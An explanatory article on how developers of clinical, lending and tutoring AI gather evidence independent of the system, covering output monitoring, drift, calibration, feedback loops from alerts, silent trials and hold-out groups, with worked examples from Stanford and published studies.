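# How developers of medical, financial and educational AI keep independent contact with patients, markets and learners

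## What counts as independent contact with patients, markets and learners

Hospitals, lenders and schools use AI systems to predict which patients will get worse overnight, which applicants will repay a loan and which pupils have understood fractions. Developers need to know whether these predictions are right and whether acting on them does any good. Most of what they learn comes through the system itself, which logs its inputs and outputs for a dashboard to chart. These records are plentiful and arrive quickly, but the system helps produce them, so its errors can pass into the records that developers use to look for errors.

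Besides reading the system's logs, developers can learn in ways that the system does not shape. They can telephone patients after discharge, trade real money in a live market, sit at the back of a classroom, or leave some cases untouched by the model for comparison. A system's domain is the part of the world it models, such as patients and their illnesses, borrowers and prices, or students and what they know. Independent contact is evidence about the domain whose selection, content and recording the system did not shape. It comes in degrees, and the practical difficulty is usually telling how independent a given piece of evidence is.

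### One prediction in a hospital, a bank and a classroom

Stanford Health Care, an academic hospital system in California, uses an alert that warns staff when a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need emergency care. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) describes how each prediction is made, from start to finish. Nurses, monitors and laboratories supply the data on a general medicine patient, and the prediction uses 31 physiological measures from that patient's electronic health record. Every 15 minutes, a model from Epic Systems, the hospital's records vendor, combines the latest values into a risk score. The model is a logistic regression, which weights each measure and converts the total into a probability.

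Developers check a model's prediction against a label, the recorded answer. Stanford's label was a call to the rapid response team, a "code" (an emergency resuscitation) or a transfer to intensive care 6 to 18 hours after the prediction. The vendor had tested the model without the six-hour gap, which Stanford's team added because a warning closer to the event leaves too little time to respond. The team tested the model on 6,232 past hospital encounters and chose a cut-off at which precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags) were both 20%. For every 100 patients flagged, 20 deteriorated, and another 80 deteriorated without being flagged.

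The decision comes next. When a patient crosses the cut-off, the nurse and the junior doctors get a message on their phones, two nurses assess the patient, and the team holds a "huddle" within two hours to agree on a plan. The outcome is what happens afterwards, in this case whether the patient recovers, stays ill or dies.

The label differs from the patient's outcome because it depends on staff decisions to call the rapid response team or transfer the patient. After a huddle, a nurse might call sooner, or might treat the patient early enough that nobody needs to call. Stanford Medicine reports that the pilot met its goal of a 20% reduction in deterioration events. That reduction could reflect healthier patients, a change in when staff call the team, or both.

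A loan score follows a similar path. An application form and a credit file represent the applicant. The label is typically whether a past borrower fell seriously behind within a fixed period. The model estimates that risk, and the lender approves, refuses or sets a price. The outcome is repayment, which can't be recorded for people the lender refuses. Statisticians call this gap selective labels. With an AI tutor, the record consists of typed answers, requests for hints and time on each problem. The label is often whether the pupil gets the next exercise right. The model estimates what the pupil knows, and the software picks an exercise or a hint. The outcome that matters to a parent is what the child can do some weeks later without the tutor.

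In all three cases, the developer sees the middle of the path clearly because the record, the score and often the decision pass through the software and reach the developer at once. The label arrives later, perhaps from another organisation's database, or perhaps never. The person at one end and the outcome at the other lie outside the software, so someone has to observe them directly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) draws the same boundary. This deployment study of Scout, a Duke University tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record, covers how staff adopted and used the tool and leaves clinical outcomes out of scope.

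### What output monitoring catches, and what it needs labels for

Output monitoring means watching what a deployed system receives and produces: inputs, scores, alerts, response quality and usage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the broader term "post-deployment monitoring" for any type of measurement once a system is in operation. The report's six categories range from whether the system still functions as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing.

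*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-part framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. System integrity monitoring checks that the software is running, catches errors, and detects unintended effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems. Performance monitoring checks that the system stays accurate as changes in medical practice alter the input data. Impact monitoring assesses whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act if the metrics change, and what action to take. Only the integrity checks are entirely output monitoring. Performance monitoring can begin with inputs and scores but eventually needs labels, and the outputs don't show whether patients benefit.

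For the problems it can detect, output monitoring is the fastest and cheapest method and has the widest coverage. A model that rescores every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, and a program can check them all for missing laboratory values or a sudden jump in the average. If a laboratory feed fails at 2:00 a.m., the logs can show it by 2:15, whereas a patient survey would never reveal it. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a method that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector is about each scan and immediately passes the estimate to the clinician. Pooling errors from several tools can also reveal a pattern. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital with three summarising tools, each of which occasionally leaves something out. The omissions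 look like noise in any one tool, but together they show that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, which engineers can fix.

Much of this watching is a search for drift, a change in the data or in what the data mean. Write *x* for a model's inputs, *y* for the label and *p* for how often each value occurs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate three kinds:

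- Covariate shift: *p(x)* changes while *p(y | x)*, the chance of the event given the inputs, stays the same. A hospital starts to admit older patients.
- Label shift: *p(y)* changes while *p(x | y)* stays the same. Flu becomes commoner in winter, but a flu patient looks as flu patients did before.
- Concept drift: *p(y | x)* changes while *p(x)* stays the same. New treatment alters what a given set of readings implies.

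Dolin and colleagues propose treating each check as a statistical test that compares data from before deployment (time *t*₀) with data from after it (time *t*₁). For accuracy or any other performance score *M*, the starting hypothesis is that *M*(*t*₀) − *M*(*t*₁) ≤ τ, where τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. The test raises an alarm if it rejects this hypothesis.

A test for covariate shift needs only the inputs, which are in the logs. A test for concept drift or lost accuracy also needs *y*, and Dolin and colleagues point out that true labels after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable. Suppose a new drug halves the risk associated with a certain pattern of vital signs. The inputs and scores look the same, so the dashboard shows no change, but the model now overstates the risk for each patient who gets the drug.

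Both Dolin and colleagues and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warn that averages can hide problems even where labels exist. For example, a model that is right for 90% of a majority group and 85% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients has an overall accuracy of 89.5%. If accuracy rises to 91% in the majority and falls to 76% in the minority, the overall figure does not change.

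Large language models also complicate the search for drift. Kellogg and colleagues argue that a sepsis model trained on one hospital's patients will predictably decay as the patients change, but that nobody can assume the same of a general model, which its makers never trained for that task or population. They suggest frequent, cheap screening by automated judges, with people reviewing the flagged cases. The judges need checking too, because their assessments are also model outputs.

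Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a risk *r*, a fraction *r* go on to have the event:

P(*y* = 1 | score = *r*) = *r*

If 500 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 100 should deteriorate. If only 60 do, the model overstates the risk and is poorly calibrated. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve instead measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stanford's validation gave 0.71. Halving every predicted risk would not change that figure, but it would ruin good calibration. The text of the Stanford alert gives staff a specific risk, "greater than 20%", so its accuracy matters to them.

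One month of data is too little to check the rate of deterioration among flagged encounters. During the pilot the model flagged about 33 encounters a month. If the true rate is 20%, six or seful of these should end in deterioration in an average month, with a standard deviation of √(33 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.3. Any count from two to eleven would be unremarkable, and a count of six would also fit a true rate of 10% or 30%. All 601 flagged encounters from the 18-month pilot would be enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. Even then, the alert may have changed the rate during the pilot, an effect known as a feedback loop.

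It is hard to establish how many developers do any of this. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a post-deployment surveillance plan. They took the figure from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which Muralidharan and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024. That review dealt with reporting, so the 9% is probably the share of devices whose public documents mention a plan, and some companies will monitor without announcing it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* supports this caution, reporting that a large proportion of the FDA's decision summaries lack even the study design or the clinical outcomes.

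Evidence from hospitals points the same way, though less starkly. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from interviews that most institutions monitored by ad hoc methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". Evidence on outcomes is scarcer than monitoring. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched public trial registries and journals for 1,357 authorised devices. They found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The FDA also receives reports that the public cannot read, so this count, too, covers only public evidence.

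### Three tests of independence

Three questions show how far a piece of evidence is independent of the system.

1. Selection: did the system influence which cases the developer sees? A lender that approves by score sees repayments only from people whom the score favoured.
2. Content: did the system influence what happened to those cases? An alert that brings a nurse to the bedside may change the course of the illness.
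3. Recording: did the system influence how anyone wrote it down? A tutor that marks its own pupils' answers supplies both the lesson and the grade.

Developers sometimes want a model to influence the content of the data. To measure how patients fare with the alert switched on, they need patients whom the alert has affected. Those patients' results don't show how ill they would have been without the alert. Estimating that requires a hold-out group, whom staff deliberately treat without the model's guidance. Developers rarely have a similar reason to let a model influence how the data is recorded.

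Evidence can pass all three tests and still be wrong. A careful outside survey can contain the wrong questions, and a recorded quantity can be a poor proxy for the one that matters.

Independent contact also differs from independent auditing, which depends on who does the checking. An outside auditor who works entirely from the developer's logs is independent of the company but has no independent contact with patients. A company employee who visits a ward and asks patients how they feel has independent contact, but the visit isn't an independent audit. Developers may need both. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring. An outside auditor can ease that fair worry but can't add information to the logs that the software never captured.

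### A chart note, a complaint form and an exam

At Stanford, a deterioration alert prompts the note that a nurse writes after it, though the note can look like a plain human observation. The alert ends with the instruction to "complete required documentation". Forms then open, which are shown in a Stanford handout on the workflow. The nurse enters who attended the huddle and how they responded to the risk, and the doctors enter the likely reason for the deterioration. If the patient still scores high, the forms return every 24 hours.

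The notes do badly on selection because they exist only for flagged patients, who made up 9.4% of encounters in the pilot, and at the chosen cut-off most patients who deteriorate are never flagged. Their content may not be independent either, since the huddle may already have changed the treatment. Recording is also a problem, because doctors have to give the reason for a deterioration on the form, which seems to assume that one has occurred and makes it awkward to write that the patient is fine. Still, the nurse has been in the room, and a developer should want to read a note that a sensor had slipped off, because that would be new information from the domain.

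Routine measurements are also less independent than they appear. Stanford Medicine surveyed 52 nurses, and 30 answered. Of those, 89.6% said the tool changed how they cared for patients, and bedside nurses described visiting flagged patients more often or assessing them in more depth. More visits can add readings to the chart, which the model uses as input. If a developer trained the next version on those records, it would learn partly from the nurses' reactions to the previous one.

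Suppose a bank's chatbot gives poor answers and also runs the form for complaining about them. The complaints pass the content test, because they are supposed to be about what the chatbot did. The problems are selection and recording. The software controls when the form appears, and a customer who gives up halfway through the conversation may never reach it. If the chatbot then reduces the complaint to a category and two sentences, the developer reads the chatbot's version of what the customer meant. A paper form would fix only the recording problem, because it would still collect complaints only from people who choose to complain. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), user complaints are also unlikely to be enough on their own for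 monitoring generative AI in health. A person who phones a random sample of customers, including those who never complained, would do much better on both selection and recording.

An exam that pupils sit without the AI tutor comes closest to independent contact, provided that teachers or an exam board set and mark it. The tutor has influenced what the pupils know, but that knowledge is what the exam is meant to measure. If only pupils who completed the tutor's course sit the exam, the results leave out those who quit, possibly because of the tutor's own difficulty settings. If the questions come from the tutor's exercise bank, a good mark may reflect familiarity with its phrasing. Even a fair exam doesn't show what the class would have scored with an ordinary textbook.

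### Why operational data may not support the claim

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine the claims people make from operational data. Companies collect this data to run and debug a system, or because a regulator requires it, and somebody later uses it to judge how good the system is compared with another. Their worked case is automated driving. They measure no system themselves, and they acknowledge that applying their proposals to other fields needs further study, though the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to cars. They identify four mismatches between the data and the claims.

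Construct mismatch arises when the recorded event is not the quality someone wants to measure. California has required companies that test autonomous vehicles to report disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to a human. An accurate count of these can still be a poor measure of safety. The number of exercises a pupil gets right with hints can likewise be a poor measure of what the pupil knows.

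Exposure mismatch means that a count of events has no denominator or an unsuitable one. Federal crash reports in the United States list incidents without the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars drive well. Severe crashes are also so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a statistical difference in safety. In a hospital, ten missed deteriorations among 200 patients is a rate 100 times higher than ten among 20,000.

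Domain mismatch occurs when a claim about a system covers conditions in which it has not run. A car's driving record is evidence only for the streets and weather it has driven in. Stanford's pilot ran in two general medicine units, so a claim about surgical wards would need separate evidence.

Lin and colleagues' category of capture and governance mismatch covers the process that generates the data: who defines an event, which events get logged, and who may see the result. They describe a tension in this process between access and independence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could compare its crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers because it held the mileage, which public crash databases lack, but it also had an interest in the answer. Lin and colleagues would keep operators involved and ask them for open definitions and methods, with outside replication where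 possible.

The capture problem overlaps with the selection and recording tests, and governance is the auditor's concern. The other mismatches can make evidence unusable even if no AI system has affected it. For example, a telephone survey of discharged patients may be wholly independent of the alert and still cover the wrong wards.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement that first sets out the claim and then what the data must contain to support it. To claim that fewer patients die with an alert than without it, a hospital needs data on deaths, a count of everyone at risk, and some patients without the alert. They add that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start, so the contract should be written before deployment. If a hospital switches on an alert in every ward on the same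 day, it has no wards left to use as a comparison.

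## When a medical model changes the outcomes used to judge it

When a hospital turns on an alert in every ward, it changes the patient outcomes it will later use to check that alert. The alert is meant to bring a nurse to the bedside. If the nurse acts in time, the patient stays well, and a comparison of predictions with recorded outcomes counts the alert as a false alarm.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. They call this a negative feedback loop, in which the model appears less accurate as the treatment works better.

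Alerts change treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a cluster-randomised trial at a Thai hospital, which randomly assigned groups rather than individuals. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it.

### A useful alert that scores worse

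Medical papers usually use "sensitivity" for recall, the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, and "positive predictive value" (PPV) for precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate.

Suppose an alert runs on 1,000 patients and flags 200 of them. If nobody responded, 100 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 800. Staff do respond, and their treatment prevents 60 of the 100 deteriorations.

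| | If nobody responded | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| PPV | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| Specificity (share of patients who stay well whom the model leaves unflagged) | 89% | 83% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients who stay well) | 97.5% | 97.5% |

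The model gave every patient the same score in both columns. Only the negative predictive value is unaffected, because it depends entirely on patients who triggered no alert. A hospital that saw the positive predictive value fall to 20% might well switch the alert off, and 60 more patients in every thousand would then deteriorate.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published deterioration model with an area under the curve of 0.86 and altered the patients' records to simulate staff responding to alerts. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, the area fell to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the altered records, the patients with the highest scores had stayed well, so most of the remaining events occurred in patients with low scores.

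In real records, this effect is hard to tell apart from a failing model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a readmission score at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for just over four years. In the last year, the monthly ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. They note that either better care or worse calibration could explain this, and the ratio doesn't show which.

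Retraining on the new records makes matters worse, because the next model will give low risk scores to patients like those whom staff rescued. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) shows that repeated retraining can even settle on a wrong score. In its example, a patient has a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A score of 30% leads to moderate treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The score then matches the records perfectly, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

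### Correcting for the treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose to work backwards from the recorded figures. Let *D* stand for deterioration, *A* for an alert and *M* for the model. CE(*M*), the causal effect of the model, is the event rate with the model in use minus the rate without it. In the example it is 6% − 12%, or −0.06. The corrected PPV is:

PPV = P(*D* | *A*) − CE(*M*) / P(*A*) = 0.20 − (−0.06 / 0.20) = 0.50

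The formula puts the prevented events back. If the alert is the model's only influence on care, then every prevented event belonged to a flagged patient. Dividing 6% of all patients by the 20% who were flagged gives 30 percentage points to add to the recorded PPV. The same reasoning corrects the sensitivity:

Sensitivity = 1 − P(*D* | no *A*) × P(no *A*) / (P(*D*) − CE(*M*)) = 1 − (0.025 × 0.80) / (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.83

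CE(*M*) is hard to find because nobody can observe the same patients without the alert. A hospital could use the event rate from the year before it introduced the model, but only if nothing else has changed since. Suppose the old rate was 12% but this year's patients are healthier, and only 10% would deteriorate without the alert. The old rate would give a PPV of 50%, when the true figure is 40%.

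Ansari and colleagues instead estimate what the treatment does and how much more of it patients now receive:

CE(*M*) = (effect of treatment on those treated after deployment × share treated after) − (effect on those treated before × share treated before)

If the alert raises the share of patients treated from 5% to 20%, and treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points in both periods, CE(*M*) is (−0.40 × 0.20) − (−0.40 × 0.05), which is again −0.06.

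This replaces one unknown with another that doctors have studied for longer. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment helps. This confounding makes a treatment's effect hard to estimate from hospital records. An analyst has to compare patients who are alike in everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can show that the records contain everything relevant. If the analyst in the example found a benefit of 30 points instead of 40, the corrected PPV would be 42.5%, which is still much closer to the truth than 20%.

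The size of this error depends on how many extra treatments each alert causes on average. When an intensive care unit is always full, an alert can change who gets a bed but not how many people do, so Ansari and colleagues expect almost no error. Their reasoning assumes that confounding is equally strong before and after deployment, which is less certain if the alert changes which patients get the beds.

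The method also assumes that the model affects outcomes only through treatment, and affects treatment only through alerts. The second assumption fails if doctors can see the scores of unflagged patients. So far the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't cover an alert like Stanford's, which rescores every patient every 15 minutes.

The evidence that the correction works comes from simulation. Ansari and colleagues simulated 100 clinicians and a million patients and varied how much weight the clinicians gave to alerts. They ran four scenarios, ranging from a new treatment that arrives together with the alert to an alert that arrives alongside another new test. When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%. The corrected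 figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios. They were least stable at high cut-offs, where few patients trigger an alert and the formula divides by a very small number. These results support the algebra, but they can't show how well a hospital would estimate the treatment effect from its own records.

Ansari and colleagues warn that the simpler approach of adding treatment to the model's inputs can backfire. Treatment is often a sign of illness, so an ordinary predictive model raises the predicted risk of the same patients whose risk the treatment has lowered. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models built from the start to estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as the chance of low blood pressure with and without early fluids. They would ideally train these models on randomised trials, because ordinary records bring back the confounding.

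### Gloomy forecasts that come true

Doctors may reserve a treatment that is scarce or has harsh side effects for patients who seem likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, to patients near the end of life. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the shortest survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

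Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups it distinguishes has widened.

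Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can make the damage permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. A hospital that requires at least 10% denies them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They die, and the next version of the model gives similar patients no chance of survival. Even if the machine has improved since then, the hospital never finds out, because none of these patients receives it.

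Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the area under the curve shows that a model has helped patients. They assume that doctors treated either every patient or none before deployment, and that afterwards the model divides patients into two groups and doctors treat only one.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the area rises | If the area falls |
|---|---|---|---|
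| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row, and the ward alert is close to the first. A developer who treats any fall in the area as a fault would be wrong in half of these cases.

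Calibration behaves differently. In the radiotherapy example the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived, so a calibration check would raise an alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. Write *x* for a patient's group, *Y*₁ for the outcome with treatment and *Y*₀ for the outcome without it. Suppose the model was calibrated on the historical data and the new policy treats one group but not the other. Then it is also calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every group *x*, at least one of these holds:

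- doctors treat the group exactly as they did before, or
- P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*) = P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*), so that the treatment makes no difference to that group.

The policy treats the two groups differently, so their scores lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, and calibration fixes the event rate in each group separately. If the score is calibrated both before and after the policy is introduced, neither group's event rate has changed. If a group's treatment changed but its event rate did not, the treatment had no effect on that rate. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not changed either group's outcomes, even if its monitoring results look reassuring.

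The theorem covers a yes-or-no outcome, one treatment, one two-valued feature and an earlier policy that was the same for everyone. It may fail with more features, because using the model could help one group and harm another with the same score, leaving their average outcome unchanged. In a real hospital, the patients may also change. If new patients are sicker, their worse outcomes could cancel out the benefit of an alert and leave the calibration looking perfect.

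Lost calibration doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients, either. In the ward example, a fifth of the flagged patients deteriorated instead of the predicted half, which was a success. In the radiotherapy example, survival was half what the model predicted, and patients were badly harmed. To distinguish either effect from a change in the mix of patients, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without the model.

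### Silent trials

The simplest way to keep a model from affecting its own labels is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases and the hospital stores the predictions where clinicians can't see them. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the outcomes reflect existing care.

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test at Stanford of software for running researchers' own models inside the hospital's record system. The test used 12 models, trained on orders from 2015 to 2021, that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. For five weeks in January and February 2023, each model ran whenever a clinician signed an order for the relevant test. All 12 did worse than they had on past data, and feedback was not the cause, because clinicians did not see the predictions. The area under the curve dropped from 0.88 to 0.83 for haemoglobin, from 0.79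 to 0.71 for sodium and from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium.

No clinician had seen a prediction, so changes in treatment prompted by the model could not explain the drop. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed, that some data in the research database did not yet exist at the moment of a live prediction, and that the research database and the live system did not always record the same item in the same way. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on results from a silent trial instead of retrospective ones. Computing for the whole trial cost less than $300, although the staff who connect such systems cost far more.

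Hospitals still use the method. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) reports a first deployment in the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system, in which radiologists could not see the AI's findings. Because the findings could not affect patients, local governance teams were able to approve the work as a service evaluation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) says that in the United States such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, though the reviewers must decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

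A silent trial measures how well the model predicts under existing care. It can't show whether staff would believe the alerts or whether their response would help. It ends when the hospital reveals the alerts, and the labels then start to change. The models in Corbin and colleagues' trial would have changed the labels in an unusual way. They were meant to discourage tests with predictable results, and a test that nobody orders has no result, so the easiest cases would have disappeared from the records. Lenders similarly have no repayment records for applicants they refuse, so some approve a few at random.

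### Hold-out groups and how large to make them

A hold-out group continues the silent trial for some patients after the hospital starts using the model for everyone else. The hospital chooses these patients at random, and a developer can retrain on their records, which the model has not affected. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who received a score but no treatment are no substitute for this group. Their doctors looked at the score and decided against treating them, often for good reasons that aren't in the records.

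Holding out more people gives a better next model and denies more people the present one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost of holding out *n* people from a population of *N* as:

total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a person treated without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. The second cost falls as *n* grows, steeply at first and then more slowly. The total is lowest when holding out one more person would raise that person's cost by as much as the slightly better model would lower everyone else's combined cost.

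Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors can lower the risk with aspirin, which carries a slight risk of its own, so they use a score to decide who should take it. In a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score refitted every five years covers about 400,000 pregnancies. The researchers count each case of pre-eclampsia as one unit of harm and assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest apparent risk. They don't have the original patient data, so they use synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve with more training cases.

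Their first method, which assumes that this improvement follows a particular curve, gives a best hold-out size of 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise choosing a larger group when in doubt, because the expected number of cases rises faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

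About 2.6% of the women would therefore go without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate 22 to 24 cases per 1,000 women without the score, and their totals imply about 20 per 1,000 with it, so the held-out women would have roughly 15 to 35 extra cases in total. The held-out share shrinks in larger populations. If the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the best hold-out size grows with the square root of *N*, so a population four times as large needs a hold-out only twice the size.

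They also prove that, as a population of *N* patients grows, the excess cost of a hold-out strategy can rise as slowly as *N*^(2/3) if the developer also updates the score more often. If the developer never updates the score, or retrains it on records that its use has affected, the excess cost rises at least in proportion to *N*. With eight times as many patients, the excess cost would rise about fourfold with a hold-out and at least eightfold without one. The proof assumes that the true risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score does more good. If either assumption is false, the case for a hold-out is weaker.

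Checking a model takes fewer patients than retraining it, but perhaps more than a hospital would expect. In the earlier example of an alert on 1,000 patients, the hospital could hold out 100. The model would still score them silently, and would have flagged 20. If ten of the 20 deteriorate, the estimated PPV is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. That is enough to reject the 20% on the dashboard, but not to tell whether the alert is excellent or mediocre, or to detect a later drop in the true PPV from 50% to 40%.

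With 1,000 held-out patients and 200 silent alerts, the interval narrows to about 43% to 57%. But treatment in this example prevents three deteriorations for every ten alerts, so staff would miss the chance to prevent about six deteriorations with 20 silent alerts and about 60 with 200.

A hospital can limit the loss by hiding a random share of the alerts. Corbin and colleagues built this option into their software, for use with a standard weighting method. If the hospital hides one alert in ten, each patient whose alert is hidden counts as ten flagged patients. Ten events among 20 patients with hidden alerts then represent 100 events among 200 flagged patients, and adding the 20 events among unflagged patients again gives a sensitivity of 83%. The estimate is no more precise than before, because it still depends on the same 20 flagged patients.

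### Withholding an alert that may help

Ansari and colleagues object to randomly withholding alerts because, once staff rely on an alert as part of normal care, a patient without it may be at greater risk or get less than a fair share of attention. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no hold-out also harms patients. A hold-out limits the harm to a small group, whereas a model that nobody can safely update gives everyone poorer scores.

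Both arguments depend on how much the alert helps, and hospitals often don't know, because researchers have tested so few devices for their effect on patient outcomes. Withholding a tool of unknown value isn't clearly a loss to the patient. This uncertainty, which ethicists call equipoise, is the usual justification for a randomised trial. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that equipoise can apply only when a model is new. Later, either the model has proved useful and withholding it disadvantages patients, or it hasn't and the hospital has no reason to keep it.

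Their own answer depends on the illness. They find a hold-out easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish model that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission within a year, because the danger is not immediate and the doctor has many other sources of information. They reject a hold-out for the Epic sepsis model, which rescores hospital patients every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could kill someone within hours. They acknowledge that inaccurate scores also do the most harm in such urgent cases, which makes checking the model more important.

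Consent doesn't fully solve the problem. Chislett and colleagues expect people who volunteer to go without a score to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them would work poorly for everyone else. Very ill patients also cannot volunteer. The researchers would therefore consider withholding scores from randomly chosen patients without individual consent where the possible harm is small and slow to develop, but they warn that patients who learn of it later may lose trust in the health service.

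Researchers in a London trial arrange consent differently, by asking patients before randomising them. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025) is the plan for the trial, which involves 200 patients, most of them recovering from surgery. Everyone who agrees wears the same sensors, but staff receive alerts for only half the participants. Nurses check both groups every four to six hours as usual. Because the groups are assigned at random, the comparison is fair, though the participants may still differ from the patients who declined.

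Hospitals can also randomise by clinic or ward. Every patient of a given doctor then gets the same care, so the doctor does not have to ignore a score for one patient and use it for the next. Doctors are also less likely to learn what the model reacts to and apply that knowledge to held-out patients. Chislett and colleagues are concerned that care would be unequal between places and that the selected clinics might serve unusual populations. Randomising by clinic also yields less information per patient, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other. With *m* patients per clinic and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. A thousand patients from ten clinics, with a correlation of 0.02, provide about as much information as 336 independent patients.

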